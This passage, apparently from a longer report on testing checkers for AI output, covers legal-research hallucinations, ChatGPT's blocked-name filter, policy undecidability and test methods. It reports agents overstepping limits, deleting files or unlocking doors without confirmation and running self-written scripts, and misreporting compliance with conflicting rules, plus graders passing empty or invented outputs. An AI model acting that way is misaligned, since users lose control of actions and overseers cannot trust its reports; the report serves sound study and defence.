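Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI wrongly answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case by its correct name, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which had described the *Casey* standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and Lexis's citator showed a positive symbol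 beside it.

Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations that its citator had flagged but kept the sentences they supported. If so, a check meant to protect readers from bad law removed the citations that were their easiest way to spot it.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that its own data suggested a much lower rate. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", meaning that each link leads to a real document. It also told users to always review citations without links. But *Reynolds* had a link, so a lawyer who reviewed only unlinked citations would have missed the error. LexisNexis did add that its product could not replace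 a lawyer's judgment.

Thomson Reuters first objected, in a statement carried by infoDOCKET, that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. The researchers had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research three times, and the company had refused. It gave them access after they released their first results, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters then replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers asked, and that the study included types of question it rarely or never saw.

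The mix of questions affects the error rate, and the researchers chose some questions to expose weaknesses. However, the tools were most accurate on the 22 questions that contained a false assumption, which are probably the least typical of a lawyer's work, and they made many errors on general research questions. The dispute was also partly about terminology. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024), Westlaw's head of product management recommended the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

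### What newer models catch and miss

Those products have changed since 2024, so the study's error rates are out of date. More recently, researchers have tested general-purpose models on both writing and checking citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

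The same researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents with search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but about 59% of the passages it flagged were correct. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors and raised far fewer false alarms. Wrong page numbers were the hardest to find, partly because free databases often lack the official ones, and GPT-5 caught only about half of these errors.

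Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed that obstacle by giving models the text of the cited page. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations that Verma had replaced with an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a page because it was about the right subject.

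A wrong page number is a fairly minor mistake, since the right page may be nearby. But a model that can't tell when a page doesn't support a claim will also struggle to catch more serious misstatements. Some of the missed errors may not have been errors, because legal analysts who reviewed a sample disagreed with 12% to 16% of the labels. On court opinions, there was also a trade-off between catching wrong pages and avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but flagged 34.9% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest but flagged only 4.1%.

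Choosing a case is also risky when none of the available ones is right. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked what the cited case had decided. The models could choose one of five descriptions or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right description with one from a different case. Six language models still chose a description in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models using little reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

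Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, wrongly chose a description in 30% of the questions with no right answer, but it also answered "none" for 26% of the questions that had one. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations.

### Real cases cited for false claims in court

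Demir reports that a public tracker run by researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026. LawSites had put the figure at 160 in mid-2025. In 933 of the 2,203 (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support, an error that checking that the authority exists would not reveal.

Liu and colleagues describe a defense lawyer's brief from May 2025, in the Pennsylvania case *Jakes v. Youngblood*. The brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for a rule about what plaintiffs must prove in a defamation suit, but the decision contains no such rule. A lawyer whose check returned a 200 for *Blackwell* would still have to read the decision to find the error.

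Invented quotations are easier for a program to catch, because it can search the decision for the quoted words. Verma shows a court filing that correctly cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but attributes to it a quotation that isn't in the decision. But a lawyer can evade this check by removing the quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who did this in *Leiske v. Kidd* and left the false legal claims in the brief. The court issued its opinion on sanctions on November 13, 2026.

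Invented cases and misused real ones often appear together. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (Fisher, 2026), decided by a New York appeals court in January 2026, the defense responded to a complaint about fake cases by citing more of them. According to the text on FindLaw, the defense's readings of real cases were also "at best strenuously attenuated, and at worst entirely inapposite".

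When courts count faulty citations, they do not always include real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes a decision that fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. The judges counted only cases that nobody could locate. They left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", although they said those citations might also deserve sanctions.

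These cases show what a look-up would miss, but they don't show that anyone ran one and trusted the result. *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which a federal court in New York considered in October 2026, offers more direct evidence of misplaced trust. According to Demir, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

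## Word lists, patterns and written rules that block or pass the wrong output

A citation look-up compares a brief with records of real decisions. Many chatbot filters are simpler and block any text that contains a word on a list.

Suppose the refund shop doesn't want its chatbot to promise delivery dates, so a programmer bans the word "guaranteed". The filter only compares letters, so it blocks "Saturday delivery is not guaranteed", which is true and useful, and passes "it will definitely arrive on Saturday", the kind of promise the shop wanted to prevent. A pattern, which describes a whole family of strings, can take in a little context. The programmer could allow "guaranteed" directly after "not", which would let the first sentence through but still block "we can't say that Saturday is guaranteed". Each exception covers one arrangement of words, much as each fix to a mathematics marker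 covers one way of writing an answer. Filters that depend on wording also miss some forbidden content when someone rephrases it, a weakness Amer and colleagues note in guardrails generally.

Filtering names is harder still, because several people can have the same one.

### The name that ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and people on social media soon found it with Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

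The language model itself could write all these names. Ars Technica found that they caused no trouble for developers who used OpenAI's models directly, outside the ChatGPT app. Zittrain wrote in The Atlantic that ChatGPT could write his name with his middle initial, but without it sometimes stopped halfway through a word. His article also appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). This behavior suggests that a separate program read the reply as it appeared on the screen and cut it off when the letters matched a blocked name.

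On December 3 OpenAI told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer", and at about the same time ChatGPT became able to write it. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still caused errors. According to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, OpenAI later said the tool had flagged "David Mayer" to protect privacy, but declined to discuss the circumstances.

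Zittrain asked OpenAI staff he had met at academic workshops about the filter. According to the Berkman Klein Center reprint, they told him it was a patch from early 2023 that covered a tiny number of names. OpenAI had added names either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. Zittrain had never complained, but someone at OpenAI had spot-checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors and added him because of what it made up. The company would not discuss anyone else's case with him, so any reasons given for the other four names are guesses.

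| Name | Reason OpenAI gave | Reason others inferred |
|---|---|---|
| David Mayer | A tool flagged it by mistake | |
| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | A spot check found fabrications | |
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | None | He threatened to sue in 2023 over a false claim about bribery |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | None | He wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of harassment |
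| Guido Scorza, Italian regulator | None | He publicized his requests that ChatGPT not use his personal data |
| David Faber, television news anchor | None | Unknown |

Ars Technica traced the filter to April 2023, when OpenAI settled Hood's complaint by agreeing to filter out the false statements. A Techdirt writer objected at the time that this was speculation, and Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, defended it in a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. What OpenAI told Zittrain supports Edwards on the filter's purpose and approximate date, but doesn't confirm that Hood's was the first name to be blocked. A threat of legal action can't be the whole explanation either, because Turley said he had never sued OpenAI, and ChatGPT had no difficulty with the name of Mark Walters, who had sued the company.

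OpenAI did not say which tool had flagged "David Mayer", or whether the flag was meant for a particular person. Reddit users suggested a member of the Rothschild family, without evidence. The New York Times wrote about a theater professor in Manchester called David Mayer, who died in 2023 at 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used that name as an alias, and the professor's family said that he had lost travel plans, payments and academic mail as a result. OpenAI would not say whether this had anything to do with ChatGPT. Whether or not the cases were connected, both lists matched a string of letters rather than a person, so they affected unrelated people with the same name.

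The filter was wrong even when it matched the right person, because it blocked true statements about him as well as false ones. Hood had complained that ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery case, when according to his lawyers he was the one who had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). A filter on his name blocks both accounts. When Zittrain asked ChatGPT who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a research center at Harvard, it named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed it, it resumed and then stopped with an error.

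OpenAI had a reason to accept this. Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will write, so blocking the name was the only dependable way to stop it from falsely accusing a particular person of crimes. That may be sensible for five or six people, but the block also affects others. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who can't get help sorting a class list because it includes a David Mayer. Anyone who knew a blocked name could also put it on a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page.

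Only OpenAI could count the harmless replies the filter stopped, because only OpenAI has the logs. Outsiders can measure wrongful blocking more easily when they have a set of inputs they know are acceptable. Althoubi had such a set in 2026 and found that the shell-command checker refused 10% of valid commands. Without one, a developer depends on complaints. Zittrain's students had noticed the block on his name at least a year before it made the news, and OpenAI was still using the filter when it did.

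### Rules that a model has to interpret

Instead of matching text against a word list or pattern, a developer can write a rule in plain English and tell the language model to follow it. No program enforces such a rule, so it isn't a checker. The model itself decides whether the rule applies, for example when it is about to delete a file. It can recognize paraphrases that a word list would miss, but it may not interpret the rule as the developer intended.

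Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, tested rules of this kind in agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular job, such as sending email or operating a smart lock. The researchers collected all 13,433 skills on the marketplace for OpenClaw, a program for running agents, in March 2026. They kept 402 that stated explicit safety rules, could change or send something, handled sensitive material and came with working code. They then tested each one in four steps:

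1. A language model summarized each rule as an action and a required safeguard. A program turned the summary into a forbidden sequence of events, such as a user's request leading to a deletion with no confirmation in between.
2. A model wrote requests that an ordinary user might make, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried them out in a sealed-off environment where nothing real could be damaged.
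3. The system recorded everything the agent did, and a model labeled the events, for example as changing data or asking for confirmation.
4. A program searched the record for the forbidden sequence. When a request came close to producing one, the system tried variations on it.

In one test, a user asked an agent to delete a document in Coda, an online document service. The skill required "explicit user confirmation in interactive mode" for deletions. The agent concluded that it was not in interactive mode, added an option that suppresses the confirmation, and deleted the document without asking the user. The request was reasonable, and no attacker was involved.

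The agent broke at least one rule in 120 of the 402 skills, or 29.9%. That figure comes from a determined search for failures, and the chance that any particular request goes wrong is probably far lower. The system made up to 50 attempts per skill and merged the records of three runs for each attempt, which by design errs toward overstating what the agent might do. Some requests claimed urgency or someone else's permission. The system chose these wordings to put pressure on a rule, though users do say such things, and the researchers excluded any request that tried to override the agent's instructions. Li and colleagues reported previously unknown security problems in 26 skills to their maintainers and to the platform. By the time they submitted the paper, the maintainers or the platform had confirmed problems in three of those skills.

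The researchers reviewed the violations by hand and found that undefined terms were among the most revealing causes. One skill for Google's office software required the agent to show a summary and ask for a "yes" before sending an email. The agent did so, and the user replied, "I'm not going to generate that content." The agent sent the email anyway, reasoning that the user had already confirmed by supplying a subject and a message. The skill didn't define confirmation or include instructions for handling a refusal.

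Other skills had rules that contradicted each other. A payment skill prohibited collecting sensitive personal information, but the service it connected to required a name, an email address and a phone number. Amazon's logic checker would label two conflicting rules "impossible" and show both to the developer. The agents in this study followed whichever rule came first or mattered most to the task, then reported that they had followed both.

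Some skills protected one operation but not another that was equally dangerous. A skill for managing remote computers required confirmation before adding a computer to its list but not before removing one or changing file permissions. An agent that removes a computer without asking breaks no written rule, because the specification omits that case. Counting the removal as a violation relies on what the skill's author probably intended.

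Five violations happened because a rule referred to a script, tool or list of approved items that did not exist. One security skill told the agent to run a script without asking for consent, but did not include the script. The agent wrote its own, about six kilobytes long, and ran it without anyone reviewing it. A conventional program would normally stop with an error if a file were missing, but an agent tries to finish the job another way, so the developer may never learn that the file is missing.

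In ten skills, the warnings came near the end, after the commands they applied to, and agents acted before reaching them. Another five violations came from safeguards designed for a person at a keyboard. A smart-home skill with more than a thousand downloads instructed the agent to always confirm before unlocking a door. Its script requested confirmation on the command line, where an agent has no keyboard, and treated the lack of an answer as a yes. This check was ordinary code, and it failed in the same way as the refund checker that accepts any answer without a readable date. The skill also had a second, general-purpose command that could operate the lock without confirmation, and the agent used that command when a user asked it to unlock the front door. The platform classed the problem as urgent and temporarily hid the skill.

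Reading the rules would not have exposed all of these problems. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate every rule for clarity, and in 46 of the 120 skills with violations (38%), it rated all the rules as well written. One highly rated rule told the agent that in "critical domains" it must inform the user, ask for confirmation and wait for explicit approval before acting. The order of steps is clear, but the rule doesn't define which domains are critical or what counts as approval. The 38% would be more informative alongside the same figure for the 282 skills in which the search found no violations. If that figure were also 38%, the ratings would not help predict which skills fail.

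The researchers recommend writing each rule so that a program could test it, for example by listing the exact replies that count as confirmation. The developer can then have a program enforce the rule, so the agent no longer has to interpret it.

### Policies that no checker can enforce perfectly

Some policies are impossible for any program to enforce without error, however clearly they are worded. As the first section explained, Amer and colleagues proved that if a chatbot could produce any string of text, a policy can have an error-free checker only if it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given output complies. Every checker for an undecidable policy, even a language model, gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs.

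Any checker for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many errors. Suppose one made only 1,000. A second program could store the right verdicts for those 1,000 outputs and use the checker for everything else. This program would never be wrong, so the policy would be decidable, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out any other finite number of errors. Nobody needs to know which outputs the checker gets wrong, because the contradiction requires only that the second program exists.

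A checker may also use the user's prompt and treat the same output differently in different conversations, so the second program needs a prompt to go with each output. It finds one by trying every prompt with every possible sequence of the model's random choices until the model produces that output. This search always ends because the model can produce any string.

The theorem also applies to cautious checkers. A checker that blocks everything an undecidable policy forbids must also block infinitely many outputs that the policy permits, and one that passes everything permitted must also pass infinitely many forbidden outputs.

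A policy against harmful code is undecidable for a reason that goes back to Alan Turing. Take any program P and build a new one:

```
simulate P, without letting it affect anything
delete all files
```

The new program deletes the files only if P finishes. A perfect checker for file-deleting programs could therefore determine, for every P, whether P finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. The theorem for false statements of arithmetic depends instead on Kurt Gödel's result that no machine can list all the true ones.

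Amer and colleagues give a third example, a policy against messages that would lead the recipient to do harm. Their proof assumes a recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that no person is like this, so the proof does not apply to persuading people.

Small changes to a policy can make it decidable.

| Policy | Can a checker be perfect? | Why |
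|---|---|---|
| Block text that contains a phrase on a list | Yes | One pass through the text settles it |
| Block false statements of arithmetic | No | No machine can list all the true ones |
| Block false statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes | An algorithm can decide them |
| Block programs that would delete files | No | The checker would have to know which programs finish |
| Block programs that would delete files within 1,000 steps | Yes | Run each program for 1,000 steps in isolation |
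| Stop a running program when it is about to delete a file | Yes | The checker sees the action before it happens |

By this standard, a list of banned names is one of the easiest policies to enforce. OpenAI's filter may have applied its list correctly, but the list wrongly included "David Mayer".

The theorem also doesn't prove that any particular product must make mistakes. Real chatbots stop at some maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs, and a table with the right verdict for each one exists in principle. But for an undecidable policy, no general method can produce that table for every length. The average error rate can also be very low. For any pattern of use, a finite set of outputs accounts for nearly everything a chatbot writes. A checker that passed only the permitted outputs in that set would let nothing forbidden through and would seldom block anything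 useful. But attackers don't choose outputs at their average frequency, so a low average error rate is a poor measure of how well a checker resists them. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend specifying, for any rule about meaning or effects, how many errors are tolerable, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker.

The last row of the table describes a better option for agents, which is to monitor the program as it runs. A monitor only has to recognize the next action, while a checker that judges the program in advance has to predict everything it will do. The monitor can be perfect if someone has specified the harmful actions exactly, it sees every action, and it can stop each one in time. The smart-home skill did not meet the last two conditions, because its check covered only one of the two commands that could unlock the door.

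## How to test and maintain a checker

People found many of the faults in the earlier sections by chance or after complaints. Developers can find some of them sooner by running a checker on inputs for which they already know the right verdict. The refund checker from the first section is a useful example because its several faults need different tests.

### Ten tests for the refund checker

Suppose it is 30 June 2026 and the shop gives refunds within 14 days of delivery. The program still uses a 30-day limit, counts from the first date in the chatbot's answer, and treats any answer containing the word "refund" as a promise. In these tests, the customer took the lamp home on the day of purchase unless the answer gives a later delivery date.

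| Chatbot's answer | Right verdict | Checker's verdict | Fault exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You bought the lamp on 16/06/2026 and can have a refund." (day 14) | Accept | Accept | None |
| The same, with 15/06/2026 (day 15) | Reject | Accept | Outdated limit |
| The same, with 01/05/2026 (day 60) | Reject | Reject | None |
| The same, with "1 May 2026" | Reject | Accept | Misses dates in words |
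| "As of 30/06/2026, you can have a refund for the lamp you bought on 01/05/2026." | Reject | Accept | Reads the wrong date |
| "We'll put the money back on your card for the lamp you bought on 01/05/2026." | Reject | Accept | Misses a promise |
| "We can't refund the lamp you bought on 01/05/2026." | Accept | Reject | Mistakes a refusal for a promise |
| "You bought the lamp on 05/06/2026, it arrived on 20/06/2026, and you can have a refund." | Accept | Accept | None yet |
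| An empty answer | Hold for a person | Accept | Lets a blank message through |
| "You bought the lamp on 31/06/2026 and can have a refund." | Hold for a person | Crash | Can't handle an impossible date |

The answers for day 14 and day 15 fall on either side of the limit in the shop's current policy, so testing them reveals the outdated limit of 30 in the program. The tester needs to take the limit from the policy, because someone who copied it from the program would try days 30 and 31, and the checker would appear to work.

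The promise on day 60 is a known wrong answer. If the checker rejects it, that shows only that the checker can still reject something, but this is worth testing. The personal-assistant system in the first section passed 67 empty checks for months, and testing each check on one known wrong answer would have exposed them.

The next three answers reword the same promise, so they should get the same verdict. This is metamorphic testing, which Xin used on mathematics markers. The refusal tests the opposite case, where a small change of wording should change the verdict. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both equivalent wordings and negation in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use tests of AI agents.

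The checker correctly accepts the answer about the lamp that arrived on 20 June, but for the wrong reason. It counts 25 days from purchase, which is within its outdated limit. If a programmer corrects the limit to 14, the checker will reject this answer, although only ten days have passed since delivery. The outdated limit had hidden the mistake of counting from purchase instead of delivery, so the programmer needs to rerun every test after the correction, including those that passed before.

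June has 30 days, so a checker that converts 31/06/2026 to a date will probably stop with an error. The tester needs to run the whole system to see what happens next. If the surrounding software carries on after an error, as OpenAI's guardrails library did by default, the customer will get the promise containing that date unchecked.

Taking the delivery date from the shop's order record fixes several of these faults at once:

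```
REFUND_DAYS = 14

check(answer, order, today):
    if answer is empty:
        return HOLD
    if not promises_refund(answer):
        return ACCEPT
    if order.delivered is missing:
        return HOLD
    if today - order.delivered > REFUND_DAYS:
        return REJECT
    return ACCEPT
```

The checker no longer needs to find a date in the text, but `promises_refund` still has to recognize promises and refusals. The checker also now depends on the order record being right. None of the ten tests would reveal a wrong delivery date in that record, because hand-written tests cover only the mistakes someone thought of.

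### Breaking rules on purpose

Mutation testing is one way to find gaps in a set of tests. A developer deliberately introduces a small fault into a program and runs the tests on the altered program, called a mutant. If they all still pass, they would also miss that fault if someone introduced it by accident. Suppose the new refund checker has only two tests: a promise on day 14 that it should accept and one on day 60 that it should reject.

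| Change to the checker | Do the two tests notice? | A test that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | Yes | The promise on day 14 |
| `REJECT` becomes `ACCEPT` | Yes | The promise on day 60 |
| 14 becomes 30 | No | A promise on day 15 |
| Remove the step that looks for a promise | No | A refusal on day 60 |
| Remove the step for a missing delivery date | No | An order without a delivery date |
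| Remove the step for an empty answer | No | An empty answer |

The tests notice two of the six changes, and the other four show which tests to add.

In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) used this method on a real checker, a program that examines bundles of files supporting published results. It recalculates the headline numbers from the files and rejects a bundle if they don't match. An outside engineer had got false numbers past it by replacing a file with the word `null`, which left the program nothing to compare. After fixing that, Hill found four more ways to get false results accepted. One was to capitalize the severity labels of failed cases, which removed those cases from the score. Another was to delete certain identifiers, because the program rejected wrong identifiers but not missing ones.

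Hill then disabled the program's 112 refusals one at a time and ran the tests after each change. The tests detected 37 of the changes and missed 75. Fixing the four faults added seven refusals but hardly improved detection. The tests then detected 39 of 119 changes, the same 37 as before plus two of the seven new ones. Writing a test for each of the 75 missed refusals raised the total to 112 of 119. Hill acknowledges that some of this gain was guaranteed, because the new tests targeted the same refusals that the measurement disabled.

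One run's perfect score of 119 out of 119 was meaningless because two tests were already failing before Hill disabled anything. Every change therefore appeared to make the tests fail. Running the tests on the unmodified program first prevents this mistake.

Hill's tests later earned a genuine perfect score, detecting all 143 changes in under six minutes. The outside engineer then got the same version of the checker to accept a bundle whose evidence was stored elsewhere on the computer. No rule prohibited this, and removing existing rules one at a time can't reveal that one is missing. Hill also cites research on 357 real software faults, 17% of which did not correspond to any of the artificial faults tested. Hill's own results come from one program that Hill both wrote and measured, so other checkers may have much better or worse tests.

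Some mutants don't change what a program does. If the shop counts whole days, replacing `> 14` with `>= 15` has no effect, so no test can detect it. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a system at Meta in which one AI agent writes faults, another looks for equivalent ones like this, and a third writes tests to catch the rest.

Language models can also target gaps in the tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele (2026) gave a model the code and its existing tests and asked for a fault that those tests would miss. A larger set of tests then confirmed whether the fault was real. Yu and colleagues used a similar approach to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench. *TestJack* (2026) applies the approach to audits of AI-written code that a grader has accepted. Auditors mutate the files that the model edited, and any mutant that still passes indicates behavior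 that the grader doesn't check.

### Testing with a program that does nothing

A developer can also run the checker on an output that plainly contains no work. If the checker accepts it, the checker is probably measuring something other than success.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The agent should refuse these and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader counts the task as a success.

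The do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o. It passed only 6% of the retail tasks, because fewer of those were impossible. A second trivial agent, which output the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks because a few of them only required certain text to appear somewhere in the reply.

Stronger models did not always beat the do-nothing agent either. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, using the same general-purpose setup for each. GPT-5 scored 30%, which is below the do-nothing score, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. These models are now old, but their results show why the do-nothing score should be reported too. Without it, a reader might take GPT-5's 30% as evidence of some skill.

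Impossible requests are still worth including because real customers make them, but the grader also needs to check that the agent explained the refusal. The original refund checker has the same gap, since it accepts an empty answer that makes no improper promise but doesn't help the customer.

Made-up output that looks complete is a harder test for a checker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, in which agents collect and clean trade records. An empty data file with tidy accompanying notes scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. The grader had compared the number of records with the number the agent reported, without checking whether the records were real.

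The same researchers also ran a simple script with no language model. It scored 96.8 out of 100, while Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5. The software around the models handled most of the difficult work, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. When the researchers gave that work to the models and compared the results with the true records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974.

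A checker that rejects empty and invented outputs may still accept a plausible mistake. Testing a checker on empty outputs is an easy first step, but someone has to read the model's actual outputs to find subtler errors.

### Auditing real outputs

In an audit, people judge a sample of real outputs and compare their judgments with the checker's verdicts. The sample has to include both accepted and rejected outputs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. This review could reveal successful runs that the graders had rejected, but not failed runs that they had accepted.

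In the first section's table, the refund checker accepted 895 answers, of which 40 were wrong, and rejected 105, of which 45 were right. An auditor who read only the rejections would find that 43% were mistaken but would see none of the 40 wrong answers that reached customers.

Suppose the checker accepts 895 answers and rejects 105, and the auditor reads 100 of each. On average, the auditor will find about 4.5 checker mistakes among the accepted answers and 43 among the rejected ones. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 24% instead of the true 8.5%, because rejections make up half the sample but only about a tenth of all answers. To correct for this, the auditor applies each sample's error rate to its own total. About 4.5% of 895 is 40 false acceptances, and about 43% of 105 is 45 false rejections, which makes 85 errors in 1,000 answers.

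In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write thousands of small checkers, each for a different false mathematical claim. Each checker decides whether an example proposed by another model disproves the claim. The researchers started to write unit tests by hand, which check one piece of code at a time, but abandoned them in favor of an audit. Judging the code was slow and subjective because the checkers used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but worked on the examples that came up.

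One of the researchers judged 177 real outputs, of which the checkers had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The researcher agreed with 99 of the acceptances and 74 of the rejections, or 97.7% of the verdicts overall. The error rates for acceptances and rejections were similar, so the mix of the two has little effect on the overall agreement rate.

The researchers traced none of the four errors to a faulty checker. They attributed one wrong rejection to instructions that described the required format incorrectly. In the other wrong rejection, they found that the supposedly false claim was true, so the model was right to offer no counterexample. They identified no outside cause for the two wrong acceptances. One of the accepted examples didn't disprove the claim, which is what the checker was supposed to test. Unless the human judgment was mistaken, a fault in that checker seems the most likely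 explanation.

The audit is good evidence that the checkers usually work on the kinds of output these models produce, but it involved one judge and a fairly small sample. With two errors in 101 acceptances, the true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. An audit is also unlikely to include rare inputs, which a hand-written test can target. This matters in training, where a model can learn to exploit a rare false acceptance. The researchers found no sign of this, but the risk is a reason to use both audits and hand-written tests.

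### How many wrong outputs to test

Developers often want to claim that a checker misses fewer than, say, 1% of wrong outputs. Suppose the true miss rate is *p*. The chance that the checker catches all of *n* independent wrong outputs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A checker that misses 1% of wrong outputs has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of catching all 300 wrong outputs in a test, and a checker with a higher miss rate has a lower chance. More generally, if a checker misses none of *n* wrong outputs, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

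| Wrong outputs tested, with no misses | Miss rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule no longer applies if the test of the checker finds even one miss. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

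The 300 outputs must all be wrong, so if a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a developer needs to judge about 3,000 of its answers to find enough. Auditing 300 accepted answers and finding no errors supports a different claim, that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong. A checker that accepts everything could pass that audit if the chatbot makes few mistakes.

The outputs must also be independent, because three hundred versions of one refund promise that differ only in the customer's name are closer to one test than to three hundred. A developer can save time by writing wrong answers on purpose, but the result then applies only to that kind of mistake, which may be easier to catch than the ones the chatbot makes.

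*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The same question applies to checkers. Finding no misses in 300 outputs puts a checker's miss rate below about 1% if the people judging the outputs would notice every miss, but only below about 2% if they would notice half.

### When a second checker adds little

A second checker lowers the miss rate only if it catches wrong answers that the first one misses. If each checker misses 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If all their misses come from the same outdated 30-day limit, they will miss the same answers, and the joint miss rate will still be 10%.

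| Why the checkers miss wrong answers | Share that both miss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated reasons | 1% |
| Half of each checker's misses come from the same wrong fact | About 5.3% |
| All of the misses come from the same wrong fact | 10% |

Two checkers can rely on the same wrong fact even if one is a program and the other is a model judge. If the judge's instructions include last year's refund policy, it will approve the same late refunds as a program written for that policy. Running both checkers on the same set of wrong answers shows how much their mistakes overlap. If each misses 10% of 300 wrong answers, both would miss about three of the same answers if their mistakes were independent, and 30 if their mistakes were identical.

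Hill found a similar problem with tests. The project had a separate collection of 16 tampered bundles, meant to prove that the checker could refuse them. The collection caught none of the 75 disabled refusals that the ordinary tests missed, because those tests already included every bundle in it.

A second checker also tends to block more right answers. If either checker can reject an answer, and each independently rejects 5% of right answers, together they reject about 9.8%. A second checker catches the most wrong answers when it gets its facts from a different source, but its false rejections are then also less likely to overlap with the first checker's, which raises the number of right answers blocked. A developer needs to measure how many more wrong answers the second checker catches and how many more right answers it blocks before deciding whether to add it.

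### Keeping facts current

A checker that passes every test today may be wrong next month. The refund limit is easier to maintain if the program stores it with a record of where it came from and who is responsible for it:

```
refund_days: 14
counted_from: delivery
source: refund policy page, "Returns"
owner: returns manager
review_by: 2026-12-01
```

A programmer can check the number against its source, and the owner has to confirm or change it by the review date. If the owner does neither, the program can send an alert and start holding refund promises for a person to review, so that the missed date doesn't go unnoticed. The owner also has to read the source each time, because approving the number from memory would leave an old mistake in place.

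The shop may change its policy the day after a review, so the review date is a fallback. A program can watch the policy page and notify the owner when it changes. A hospital can do the same for its drug codes, which would have drawn attention to the amiodarone alert in 2009. This notification won't help if the shop changes its practice without updating the page.

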